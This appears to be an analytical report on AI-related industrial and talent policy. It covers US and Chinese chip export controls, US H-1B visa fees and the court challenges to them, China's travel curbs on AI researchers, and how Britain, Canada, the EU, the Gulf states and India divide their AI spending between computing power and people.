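The Chinese state puts more of its own money into companies. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two phases combined. That amount can't be compared directly with the American $39 billion, because the Chinese fund buys shares and is meant to earn a return, and neither figure includes tax breaks or local subsidies.

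China also uses its electricity to support its chipmakers. Since 2022 a national programme has steered data centres towards western provinces, where power is cheap. Some local governments have reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. Huawei's flagship system is less efficient than Nvidia's, and its electricity costs 2.5 times as much for the same computation. Halving the price Huawei's users pay for power would reduce that to 1.25 times.

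Chinese planners have emphasized elite researchers more than the Action Plan does. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, made building a team of top AI specialists a leading priority and called for recruiting abroad. In 2019 the education ministry approved the country's first undergraduate degrees in AI, at 35 universities.

### What they deny each other

American controls on chips for China have become tighter overall since 2022, but with several reversals.

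| Date | American action | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and Americans' work for advanced Chinese chip factories | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Restricted chips that Nvidia had altered to meet the 2022 limits | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Set limits on chip exports to most of the world (the AI Diffusion Rule) | No change, since the government never enforced it |
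| April 2025 | Required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
| July to August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Opened the more powerful H200 to case-by-case licensing, with a 25 percent share for the government | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

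The early changes to the export rules were reactions to Nvidia's designs. The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data very quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling. In 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and set a limit of 4,800 on total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400.

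In December 2025, President Trump moved to allow sales to China of the H200, which scores about 15,800. That is more than three times the 2023 limit and over six times the score of the H20, which his administration had blocked that April. Officials argued that selling older chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The government also stood to earn money from the sales, so it is hard to explain these decisions purely as an effort to hold China back.

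In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, which Washington had allowed to be sold to China, and told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. They accepted less compute to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, which makes sense if they expected Washington to reverse its policy again. China has also tightened and relaxed its restrictions on mineral exports during trade negotiations.

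Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. The rule is meant to limit China's use of American chips to train its best models, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American* (2026). A week earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, which is suspected of diverting chips to China.

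The Vanguard USA reports that data centre operators already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Operators must check who owns or controls their customers, and they can't avoid the limit by splitting work between linked data centres. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so a Chinese shopping site can still rent chips to recommend products. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, about eighteen months after the administration said it would not enforce it.

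Both governments also restrict American investment in Chinese technology. Since January 2025, the United States has barred some American investments in Chinese AI and chip companies and required investors to report others, because it doesn't want American money and expertise to help Chinese companies. China has moved to limit American investment in its sensitive technology companies to keep Americans from gaining control of Chinese technology.

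### Americans in Chinese chip factories

The October 2022 rule restricted people as well as goods. American citizens, permanent residents and companies now need a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even with equipment that contains nothing American. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American equipment makers withdrew engineers from Chinese factories.

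The restriction on Americans denied China tacit knowledge, since a factory may struggle to run a machine well after the engineer who maintains it goes home. In 2023 the Commerce Department exempted Americans working for companies based in the United States or close allies. The restriction now applies mainly to those with Chinese employers, who may have to choose between their job and their American nationality or residence.

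The rule restricts Americans who help China make chips, but it doesn't stop an American from taking a research job at DeepSeek and helping to design models. That fits a government that sees AI as a race for resources. But few Americans work for Chinese AI developers, so officials may have seen no need for a wider rule.

### The $100,000 H-1B payment

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign specialists, usually for three years at first and six at most. Companies compete for 85,000 new places a year, while universities are exempt from that cap. In September 2025 Trump signed a proclamation that required employers to pay $100,000 with certain new applications. Until then the visa had cost between $1,700 and $4,500, according to CBS News' *How the White House's $100,000 H-1B visa fee is impacting America's ability*.

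Trump gave his reasons in the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025). He said that companies, especially those supplying outsourced computer staff, had used the H-1B visa to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers. He cited a study that found employers paid 36 percent less for entry-level H-1B staff. He added that the number of foreign STEM workers had more than doubled between 2000 and 2019, while total STEM employment had grown by 44.5 percent.

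Trump also argued that cheap foreign labour put American leadership in technology at risk by discouraging Americans from technical careers. So he presented the payment partly as a talent policy, which depends on more Americans training for these jobs. As evidence, he cited a 2017 study that estimated that 6.1 to 10.8 percent more American computer scientists would have had jobs in 2001 without foreign recruits. That may support his case on ordinary programming jobs, but it is weak evidence of whether Americans could replace the foreign researchers in today's AI laboratories. Two months after signing the proclamation, he told Fox News that the country had to "bring in talent" because Americans lacked certain skills.

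The H-1B payment applied mainly to people hired from abroad. It wasn't required when foreigners already in the United States on another visa, such as recent graduates, switched to an H-1B, or when existing holders renewed. The homeland security secretary can also exempt a person, a company or a whole industry in the national interest, so the administration could exempt AI developers without changing the policy.

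A flat payment is a much heavier burden on employers of lower-paid staff. Spread over three years, $100,000 adds the equivalent of 42 percent to an $80,000 annual salary and 17 percent to a $200,000 salary. The full payment is 0.1 percent of a $100 million pay package like those Meta has offered. Established researchers can also apply for the O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability, which the proclamation didn't affect. The payment was therefore unlikely to keep out many stars, and more likely to keep out researchers at the start of their careers, whose potential was not yet clear.

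### What happened to hiring

The Tribune's *Trump extends $100K H-1B fee requirement for another year* reports figures from Trump's proclamation extending the policy. By September 2026, employers had paid the $100,000 fee for just over 700 petitions, or about $70 million in all. Requests to bring H-1B workers from abroad fell by nearly 97 percent between the hiring seasons for the 2025 and 2027 fiscal years. Registrations by large outsourcing firms dropped from 24,946 to 2,055.

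The administration also cited a rise in the share of registrants with an American master's degree or higher, from 45.1 to 66.1 percent, as evidence that more skilled people were getting visas. But the share would have risen just as much if the number of these graduates had stayed the same and the number of other registrants had fallen by 58 percent. A new selection system favouring higher-paid jobs also began in the same period, so the change can't be attributed to the payment alone.

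Filings by Meta and Google fell by roughly half after the payment began, according to Labor Department figures in Business Standard (2026). Nvidia's rose from 369 in the first quarter of 2025 to 434 a year later. These filings also cover renewals and people already in the country, for whom no payment was due, so much of the fall at Meta and Google may have had other causes, such as less hiring.

Unemployment among recent graduates hardly changed, going from 5.8 percent in September 2025 to 5.7 percent the following June. Nine months may be too short to show much benefit for them, and employers may also have moved jobs abroad instead of hiring them. Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School, says multinational companies that can't get H-1B visas tend to expand their foreign offices (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas*). Start-ups usually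 can't do this. Research Glennon cites found that start-ups that missed out on H-1B workers were less likely to patent or to reach a successful sale or stock market listing.

A researcher in an American company's Toronto office still works for that company, so the company loses less than the United States does. A start-up that can't hire the researcher at all loses more than the company does. One of those start-ups could become the next important AI company, though nobody can show which hires would have made it succeed.

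### The courts and a second fee

Most court decisions so far have gone against the $100,000 payment. In June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that had challenged it, because he considered it an unlawful tax, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). On 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend his ruling during the government's appeal, according to National Law Review's *September 2026 H-1B Changes* (2026).

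Trump extended the payment in September for another year anyway. On 30 September a judge in California also blocked it, because the agencies had not sought public comment or considered alternatives, according to Mint's *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle*. The government could fix this by starting again with the proper procedure. It has also won one case. Financial Express' *Huge relief for Indian H-1B workers* reports that a judge dismissed the US Chamber of Commerce's claim that Trump lacked the authority to set the payment, and that the Chamber has appealed.

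In August 2026 the administration tried another approach. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a fee of $103,265 on every petition that counts towards the annual cap, on top of any other payment. Osmonbekov explains that officials calculated the fee by dividing the roughly $8.8 billion a year that the government spends on immigration by 85,000 visas. Elizabeth Ricci, an immigration lawyer, told her that the reasoning contradicts itself, because the fee can't both raise that money and persuade companies to hire Americans instead.

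The proposed fee would affect different people from the original payment.

| New H-1B petition for | $100,000 payment (blocked) | Proposed $103,265 fee |
|---|---|---|
| A graduate already in the US, hired by an AI company | No | Yes |
| A researcher abroad, hired by an AI company | Yes | Yes |
| A researcher abroad, hired by a university | Yes | No |
| An existing H-1B worker renewing with the same company | No | No |

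The proposed fee would probably do more harm to AI companies, because it would apply to foreign graduates of American universities, whom they could previously hire without the payment. If both came into force, a company hiring from abroad could owe $203,265. The department estimates that 76 percent of the small employers it analysed would feel a significant economic effect.

As of early October, neither charge was in effect, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). The department had not issued a final rule on the $103,265 fee, and immigration officials said they would collect the $100,000 if a higher court let them. A company recruiting for 2027 therefore can't be sure what it will cost to hire a foreign researcher, and this uncertainty may discourage some employers even while neither charge applies.

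Another order from September 2026 directs agencies to consider whether a company sponsoring H-1B workers has recently laid off Americans in similar jobs. This could make it harder for Meta, which has announced layoffs, to bring in foreign researchers.

### Foreign students

The administration has also tried to limit how long foreign students can stay. A rule published in July 2026 would have admitted them for up to four years at a time, which is often too short for a doctorate, and made it harder to change fields. A judge struck the rule down on 16 November, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026). The next day, another judge suspended guidance that had stopped foreign students from taking elective internships for credit, according to Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026). Internships let AI companies try out doctoral students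 before offering them jobs.

US policy on Chinese students has changed direction more than once. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to graduate students it links to China's effort to turn civilian technology into weapons. In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively", but in August President Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Students choosing where to spend five years on a doctorate may well trust neither statement.

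### China's offer to foreign scientists

The Straits Times reports that China has made recruiting the world's best scientists a national priority and offers generous research grants and a new visa. The K visa, for young graduates in science and technology, began on 1 October 2025, ten days after the American payment took effect. Beijing had announced the visa in August, so it wasn't a response to the payment. Applicants don't need an employer to sponsor them, as H-1B applicants do. But the announcement mentioned academic exchange and business activity and didn't clearly allow holders to take an ordinary job.

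The K visa provoked complaints from Chinese internet users who feared competition for jobs at a time of high youth unemployment. China therefore faces some of the same hostility to foreign workers as the United States. But its leaders don't have to win competitive elections, and they kept the visa. This is consistent with the idea that electoral pressure discourages governments from recruiting abroad, though a single visa doesn't prove much.

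China seems to have attracted few foreign researchers so far. In the 2025 conference sample, very few of the researchers working in China had earned their first degrees abroad, though the K visa was too new to have affected that count.

### China's limits on its own researchers

China has tightened its control over AI staff in stages. In 2025 officials told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but did not forbid it, according to the Wall Street Journal. Some engineers already had to report their foreign travel plans, but didn't always need approval. In May 2026 unnamed people told Bloomberg that selected staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed permission before going abroad. The Straits Times carried the report under the title *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*.

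In late September, unnamed people told Bloomberg that officials had extended the requirement to seek approval for travel to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* says it was unclear whether all the executives' families had to comply. The ministry of industry did not answer Bloomberg's requests for comment, nor did the two companies in May. Reports of the requirement therefore rest on anonymous accounts, although it resembles rules that China has long applied to nuclear scientists and executives of state companies.

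Under public exit rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, China can ban citizens from leaving the country if they break its rules on importing and exporting technology, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Those who do something illegal abroad can face a ban of six months to three years after they return. These bans follow an alleged offence, whereas the reported approval system covers people because of their importance, even if they have done nothing wrong.

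The approval system works much like an export licence for chips. Officials list the people they consider strategically important and require them to get permission before crossing the border. Bloomberg's sources said that officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. Restricting families as well probably makes listed people less likely to stay abroad, since a researcher whose spouse and children are in China has a strong reason to return.

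China's leading laboratories publish most details of their models, so the curbs make more sense as a way to protect tacit knowledge and unpublished work. They also stop American companies from hiring the researchers.

But researchers can respond to a restriction before it reaches them. Suppose an engineer values a career abroad at *A* and a career in China at *C*. If they start in China, there is a chance *q* that they will later get an offer abroad that would be worth an extra *G*. If *r* is their chance of being on the restricted list by then, they will start in China only if:

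*C* + (1 − *r*) × *q* × *G* > *A*

Suppose *A* is 100, *C* is 90, *q* is 30 percent and *G* is 50. With no restrictions (*r* = 0), starting in China is worth 105, so the engineer stays. If restriction is certain (*r* = 1), starting there is worth only 90, so they leave while they still can. With these values, they leave if they think the chance of restriction is more than one in three. The same calculation applies to a Chinese researcher in California deciding whether to go home.

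An average programmer can expect never to be on the list. People who think they will become leading researchers are the most likely to expect to be listed, and they are the ones China most wants to keep. Bloomberg's sources say officials intend to add more names over time, which would raise *r* for everyone. Bloomberg also warns that the curbs may lead ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers and could make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit.

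Exit bans may also worry foreign recruits. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that China could define the grounds for bans vaguely, and he pointed to reports of bans on foreigners. His example was an American political analyst whom China detained in June 2026 on suspicion of breaking its laws, so it shows little about how China would treat an AI researcher.

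It is too early to say how many people the curbs have put off, because the 2025 conference count came before the approval system. If more new graduates leave in 2027 and 2028 while fewer established researchers return, China may be losing people because of the curbs. If departures of senior staff fall and nothing else changes, the curbs will have done what officials wanted.

### Manus

The sale of the AI company Manus made Chinese officials more anxious about losing technology and people. Manus started in China, moved to Singapore and then agreed to a $2 billion takeover by Meta. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the deal. While officials investigated the deal, they barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Straits Times. Bloomberg's sources said the wider travel curbs were not necessarily connected to Manus.

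Hogarth had expected states to block foreign takeovers of their AI companies, but China went further by also limiting where Manus's founders could go. Undoing Meta's purchase of Manus would return the company to its previous owners, but Meta's engineers may already have learned from working with Manus staff. A government that wants to protect know-how is much safer stopping a deal before the two teams start working together.

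Other Chinese founders may conclude that moving a company to Singapore doesn't put it beyond Beijing's reach. Some will probably stay in China, while others may start their next company abroad so that Beijing has less to claim.

### What each government wants to protect

Trump charged for H-1B workers mainly to protect Americans' jobs and wages, and his main security argument was that foreign workers discouraged Americans from pursuing technical careers. China's State Council said the exit rules would protect "national sovereignty, security, and development interests". The US government worries mostly about the effect of foreigners arriving, while the Chinese government worries mostly about what its own people might take with them when they leave.

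The American government's main stated concern about chips is security, including China's military use of AI. China wants to make its own chips so that no foreign government can cut off its supply. The two governments disagree much less about the value of compute than about what to do with researchers. Both countries' policies on people are contradictory. The American government wants its companies to win the AI race, but it has tried to make the foreign researchers they depend on more expensive to hire.

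The table compares the main measures as of November 2026.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Resources: build** | Chip factory subsidies, faster permits and federal land for data centres | State chip fund, new power lines, cheap electricity for data centres using Chinese chips |
| **Resources: deny** | Controls on chips, memory, chipmaking equipment and remote access | Controls on mineral exports |
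| **Companies** | Limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chips | Limits on American investment; order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus |
| **Talent: train** | Apprenticeships for electricians and technicians, research training at national laboratories | Undergraduate degrees in AI |
| **Talent: admit** | $100,000 H-1B payment, blocked by courts; $103,265 fee, proposed | K visa, research grants, recruitment programmes |
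| **Talent: keep or restrict** | Licences for Americans who help advanced Chinese chip factories | Travel approval for selected AI staff and some families (unnamed sources); public exit rules since September 2026 |

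## How other governments divide money between computing power and people

Most governments have no realistic chance of matching the United States or China in AI. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argues that they are in a different competition. The United States and China compete for the best models, where coming second is a loss that grows over time. Every other country relies on someone else for at least one necessary input, such as Taiwan's chips or China's refined rare earths. It can choose which dependencies to accept, and on what terms, but it can't avoid them all.

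Späth thinks these countries can still get most of what they want from AI, because freely available models catch up with the best proprietary ones within three to six months. Running such a model takes far less compute than training one. He admits the argument could fail if leading developers found a way to stop others from copying their models through distillation.

Späth's argument is more convincing about these countries than about the United States and China. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, suggests that AI may look like a contest between nations partly because a few American and Chinese companies are fighting over market share. But the essay agrees that other countries harm themselves by copying the superpowers.

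Späth also calls talent the most durable advantage in AI, because nobody can copy or stockpile a researcher and training someone to build leading models takes about a decade. If he is right, smaller countries have good reason to spend heavily on people. But most of their AI budgets favour compute, though the totals are hard to compare because ministers often announce companies' planned investments alongside public money.

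### Britain

Britain has committed £2 billion to expand public compute twentyfold by 2030, according to the first-year review of the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). That sum probably includes the £750 million set aside for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. If the world's AI compute only doubled each year, well below its recent growth, it would still grow 32-fold over the five years of Britain's expansion, so Britain's public systems would end up with a smaller share of the world total than they had at the start.

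Most of the money in the larger British figures is private. The review credits five "AI Growth Zones", where data centres get help with planning and power, with £28.2 billion of investment. The government's targeted funding is £5 million per zone, or £25 million in total. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has claimed £68 billion of investment in AI infrastructure and research (City AM, *AI minister promises UK visa fast-track for global talent*), which is 34 times the public compute budget.

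The Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies. Start-ups can spend the money on chips or salaries, so it can support either race. The unit also offers founders fast-track visas and up to a million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work). It made its first equity investment in 2026. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* reports that the unit's £180 million programme for buying technology from British firms awarded its first two contracts on 2 December. Most of that programme's spending was therefore still only planned.

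Recruiting researchers gets much less money. The £54 million Global Talent Fund, which was never only for AI, pays relocation and research costs at 12 institutions over five years. It aims to bring in 60 to 80 people, including the teams of lead researchers, according to UKRO's *UK universities and research institutes delivering the Global Talent Fund announced*. By June 2026 the government had named 18 recruits. Of the ten newest, listed in the UK government's *More leading researchers brought to the UK, while Horizon Europe performance strengthens*, five came from American universities and three have some connection with AI. The rest include a specialist in fruit flies' brains and an expert on the air around offshore wind farms. They may be excellent appointments, but they won't help Britain build leading AI models.

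The government had also announced £25 million specifically to attract AI talent. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge part of new Global Talent Fund plan* puts all the money for attracting researchers at over £115 million, about a seventeenth of the compute budget. But the government also expects to spend more than £5 billion on "talent" over its next spending period, which would exceed the compute budget. That total covers every field of research, so neither comparison shows how Britain divides its AI money.

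Britain has had more success hiring AI specialists for itself. Its AI Security Institute, which tests companies' advanced models for dangerous abilities, has over 100 technical staff, including former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The government set up a recruitment team that works like a private headhunter to find them. Testing models gives the state expertise without giving Britain a leading model of its own.

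The UK government has also made it cheaper and easier for some researchers to come. In January 2026 it promised to refund visa fees for selected specialists (Singh, 2026, *UK to reimburse Global Talent visa fees*). The Global Talent visa costs £766 per person and doesn't require a job offer. Applicants also pay a health surcharge of £1,035 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *UK to expand research visa route to more than 100 companies*. A researcher and a partner coming for five years would owe £11,882, including £1,532 in application fees. If the government refunded only those fees, the couple would still pay 87 percent of the total.

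In August the British government let more than 100 companies use a fast-track version of the visa that had mostly served universities and research institutes. The Straits Times' *Britain seeks to bring in more scientists by expanding research visa route* presents this as an attempt to benefit from American visa restrictions. The companies it names are the drug maker AstraZeneca and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, neither of which builds leading AI models. The government has also been tightening other immigration rules under pressure from the Reform UK party, so a government can evidently court a small number of scientists even when voters are hostile to immigration.

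Most of the new AI money in the UK's autumn 2026 budget went to security rather than computing power or people. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, puts the AI package at more than £700 million, while ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) puts it at over £600 million. By techUK's count, more than £415 million is for security, including £120 million for the AI Security Institute. The clearest item for training is a chip design academy, at £18 million to £20 million.

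### Canada and the European Union

Canada has announced the largest group of recruits. In August 2026 it named 64 scholars who will move to Canadian universities, 48 of them from the United States (Riehl, 2026, *Canada poaches 64 global scholars in bid to bolster domestic talent pipeline*). Four are coming from Britain, which is running its own recruitment drive. The scholars will receive C$504 million over eight years, or nearly C$1 million a year each. The whole programme is worth C$1.7 billion.

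The Canadian government's AI compute strategy, announced in December 2024, offers up to C$2 billion in support, including public supercomputers, help for companies that build data centres and subsidies for smaller firms that rent chips. On paper, this brings Canada close to an even split between computing power and people, although the compute money is for AI, while the scholars also work on subjects such as health and the environment. Canada also benefited from the timing, since the Trump administration had cut billions of dollars from American research funding. Some of these scholars might have gone to any country that offered them a secure post.

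The European Union favours compute much more heavily. It plans to build "AI gigafactories", large data centres for training advanced models, with €20 billion of public and private investment. Späth reports repeated delays, with bidding due to open only in July 2026. "Choose Europe", the EU's campaign to attract researchers in all fields, has €500 million, a fortieth as much. France has a separate €100 million scheme, according to Times Higher Education's *UK finally unveils £54 million global talent scheme* (2025). Companies will provide part of the gigafactory money, so the gap in public funding is smaller than the difference between these totals.

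If the EU divided the €500 million among 1,000 researchers, each would get €500,000. That could pay for several years at a university, but it would hardly influence someone with an offer from Meta. Späth says the pay gap is so large that European-trained researchers routinely move to American laboratories. Others work for American companies without moving. For example, Google's DeepMind in London is one of the largest groups of leading AI researchers outside the United States.

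### The Gulf states

Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar use their capital and cheap energy to obtain data centres. When President Trump visited in May 2025, the three countries promised to invest around $2 trillion. The deals also included airliners and weapons, although Späth describes the whole sum as AI-related, and a promise to invest does not guarantee that a data centre will be built.

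The plans for particular projects are much smaller. Saudi Arabia aims to have 1.8 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030 for $18 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt. The total is less than 1 percent of the three countries' combined promise. Stargate, a project by American technology companies and Abu Dhabi's state-backed investment fund MGX, has a budget of $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. The Saudi figure probably excludes the cost of most of the chips, which tenants may bring themselves.

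Abu Dhabi also plans a 5-gigawatt campus that will host several American cloud companies. Such a project brings the Emirates rent and some influence with Washington, but it gives researchers little reason to move there, because an engineer in California can train a model on chips in Abu Dhabi.

The Emirates attracted AI researchers mostly by means other than building giant data centres. Abu Dhabi founded a university devoted to AI in 2019 and hired its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon. In 2023 a government research institute there released Falcon, a family of language models that for a time ranked among the best freely available ones. Its developers trained the largest version on computers rented from Amazon, using about 7 million GPU-hours. The Emirates therefore had the people and the money before they had the giant data centres. They now also offer a special visa for AI specialists.

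### India

India has more trouble keeping engineers than producing them. In March 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission with about ₹10,400 crore (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years, allotting about 44 percent to compute and 8.5 percent to training. Most of the rest was for start-ups, applications and Indian-made models. By late 2025 the government said it had made more than 38,000 GPUs available at a subsidised price of about ₹65 an hour (under $1).

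Private pledges far exceed public spending in India too. In late 2025 Google and Microsoft pledged a combined $32.5 billion for the country, about 26 times the mission's budget. The data centres this money funds will serve the companies' customers around the world as well as Indian developers.

MacroPolo, the think tank that counted conference authors, found that nearly all the leading AI researchers with Indian first degrees worked abroad in 2019. By 2022 about a fifth had stayed in India. The subsidised chips can't explain this improvement because they came later. Emigration continues. Indians receive about seven in ten American H-1B visas, and Britain granted them 352 Global Talent visas in the third quarter of 2025, according to allAfrica's *Le Royaume-Uni accélère la chasse aux cerveaux dans le continent*. The British visa also covers artists and academics in other fields.

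Some engineers do return to India. Vivek Raghavan earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, came back to work on India's digital identity system and later co-founded Sarvam AI. In 2025 the government chose Sarvam to build an Indian language model and gave it access to 4,096 advanced Nvidia chips. Raghavan had returned many years earlier, so the chips weren't what brought him back, but they helped him do more in India. India also pays scientists of Indian origin to visit its institutions for a month or two a year, which is cheaper than persuading them to move.

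The American payment for H-1B workers could keep more engineers in India, though some of them may work in American companies' Indian offices.

The table separates what governments have committed from money that is private or mixed.

| | Public money for compute | Public money for people | Private or mixed plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £2 billion by 2030 | Over £115 million to attract researchers, all fields | £28.2 billion in AI Growth Zones |
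| Canada | Up to C$2 billion | C$1.7 billion, all fields | Data centres that part of the C$2 billion subsidises |
| European Union | Part of the gigafactory plan | €500 million, all fields | €20 billion for gigafactories, including the public share |
| Gulf states | Mixed with commercial investment by state funds | AI university and visas; no combined total | $18 billion in Saudi Arabia; part of Stargate's $500 billion |
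| India | About $550 million | About $106 million for training | $32.5 billion from Google and Microsoft |

Even the first two columns show commitments. The amount a government has actually spent is usually smaller and harder to find.

### Whether researchers follow compute

Demand for public compute in Britain seems strong. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU-hours. That would keep about 7,600 chips busy for a year, more than the roughly 5,400 in Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI system.

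Those requests may overstate demand, because applicants for a subsidised resource have a reason to ask for more than they need, and Sovereign AI has a reason to publicise the demand. The figure also doesn't show whether anyone moved to Britain, or stayed there, because of the computing power. Sovereign AI offers money and visas in the same package, so a founder who moved might have come for one of those instead.

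While the world is short of compute, a government with working AI chips can nearly always find someone to use them. If the country has few researchers, its data centres are therefore more likely to fill with foreign companies' work than to sit idle. This may be good business, but it does little to build local expertise.

Compute may well attract people who want to train the largest models, as DeepSeek's founder says, but public systems like Isambard-AI are too small to compete for those people. Such systems should matter more to university researchers, who can't buy large numbers of chips themselves. Even so, when CSET asked academics what might draw them into industry, more of them named pay than compute.

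Britain could use its own records of applications for public compute to test whether that compute helps attract talent. It could compare start-ups that narrowly won compute with those that narrowly missed out, then check which hired more researchers from abroad and which were still in Britain three years later. If the winners did no better, compute would be a poor way to recruit, even if the machines were heavily used.

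### Whether to specialise in people

A smaller country can add little to the world's supply of compute. Britain's £2 billion (about $2.7 billion) is what the biggest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters in about a day and a half in 2026. The same money would pay 1,000 researchers £400,000 a year for five years. That salary is far below Meta's best offers but more than most academics earn anywhere. Money spent on researchers also keeps its value longer, because they keep learning while chips age quickly.

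Canada shows how well such a policy can work. Riehl points out that two of its most important AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton, came from Britain and the United States. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition system that helped start the deep learning boom, and trained it on two graphics cards made for video games.

Canada's success also shows the policy's main weakness. Google bought the three researchers' company the next year for a reported $44 million. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, moved to California and later helped found OpenAI. Canada had paid for much of the research, but American companies made most of the money from it. A Canadian laboratory would also need far more than two graphics cards to produce a comparable advance now.

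Emigration makes training more expensive for the country that pays for it:

cost per researcher who stays = cost of training one ÷ share who stay

Europe keeps about 60 percent of its leading conference authors, so each one who stays costs 1.7 times as much as training one person. At India's 2022 rate of one in five, the multiple is five. This calculation overstates the cost because it assumes that everyone who leaves contributes nothing, when some return and others invest or hire at home. Recruiting established researchers, as Canada is doing, avoids the training cost, but people who have moved once for a better offer may well do so again.

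Higher salaries alone may not keep the most ambitious researchers, who also need chips for their experiments. A country could rent those chips abroad, as Falcon's developers did, and spend its own money on people. It would then depend on the government of whichever country hosts or supplies the chips. The American AI Diffusion Rule would have limited chip exports to India, the Emirates and some EU members, including Poland, while exempting Britain and Canada. Washington never enforced the rule, but a later administration might try again, which is a risk for any country that relies on rented chips.
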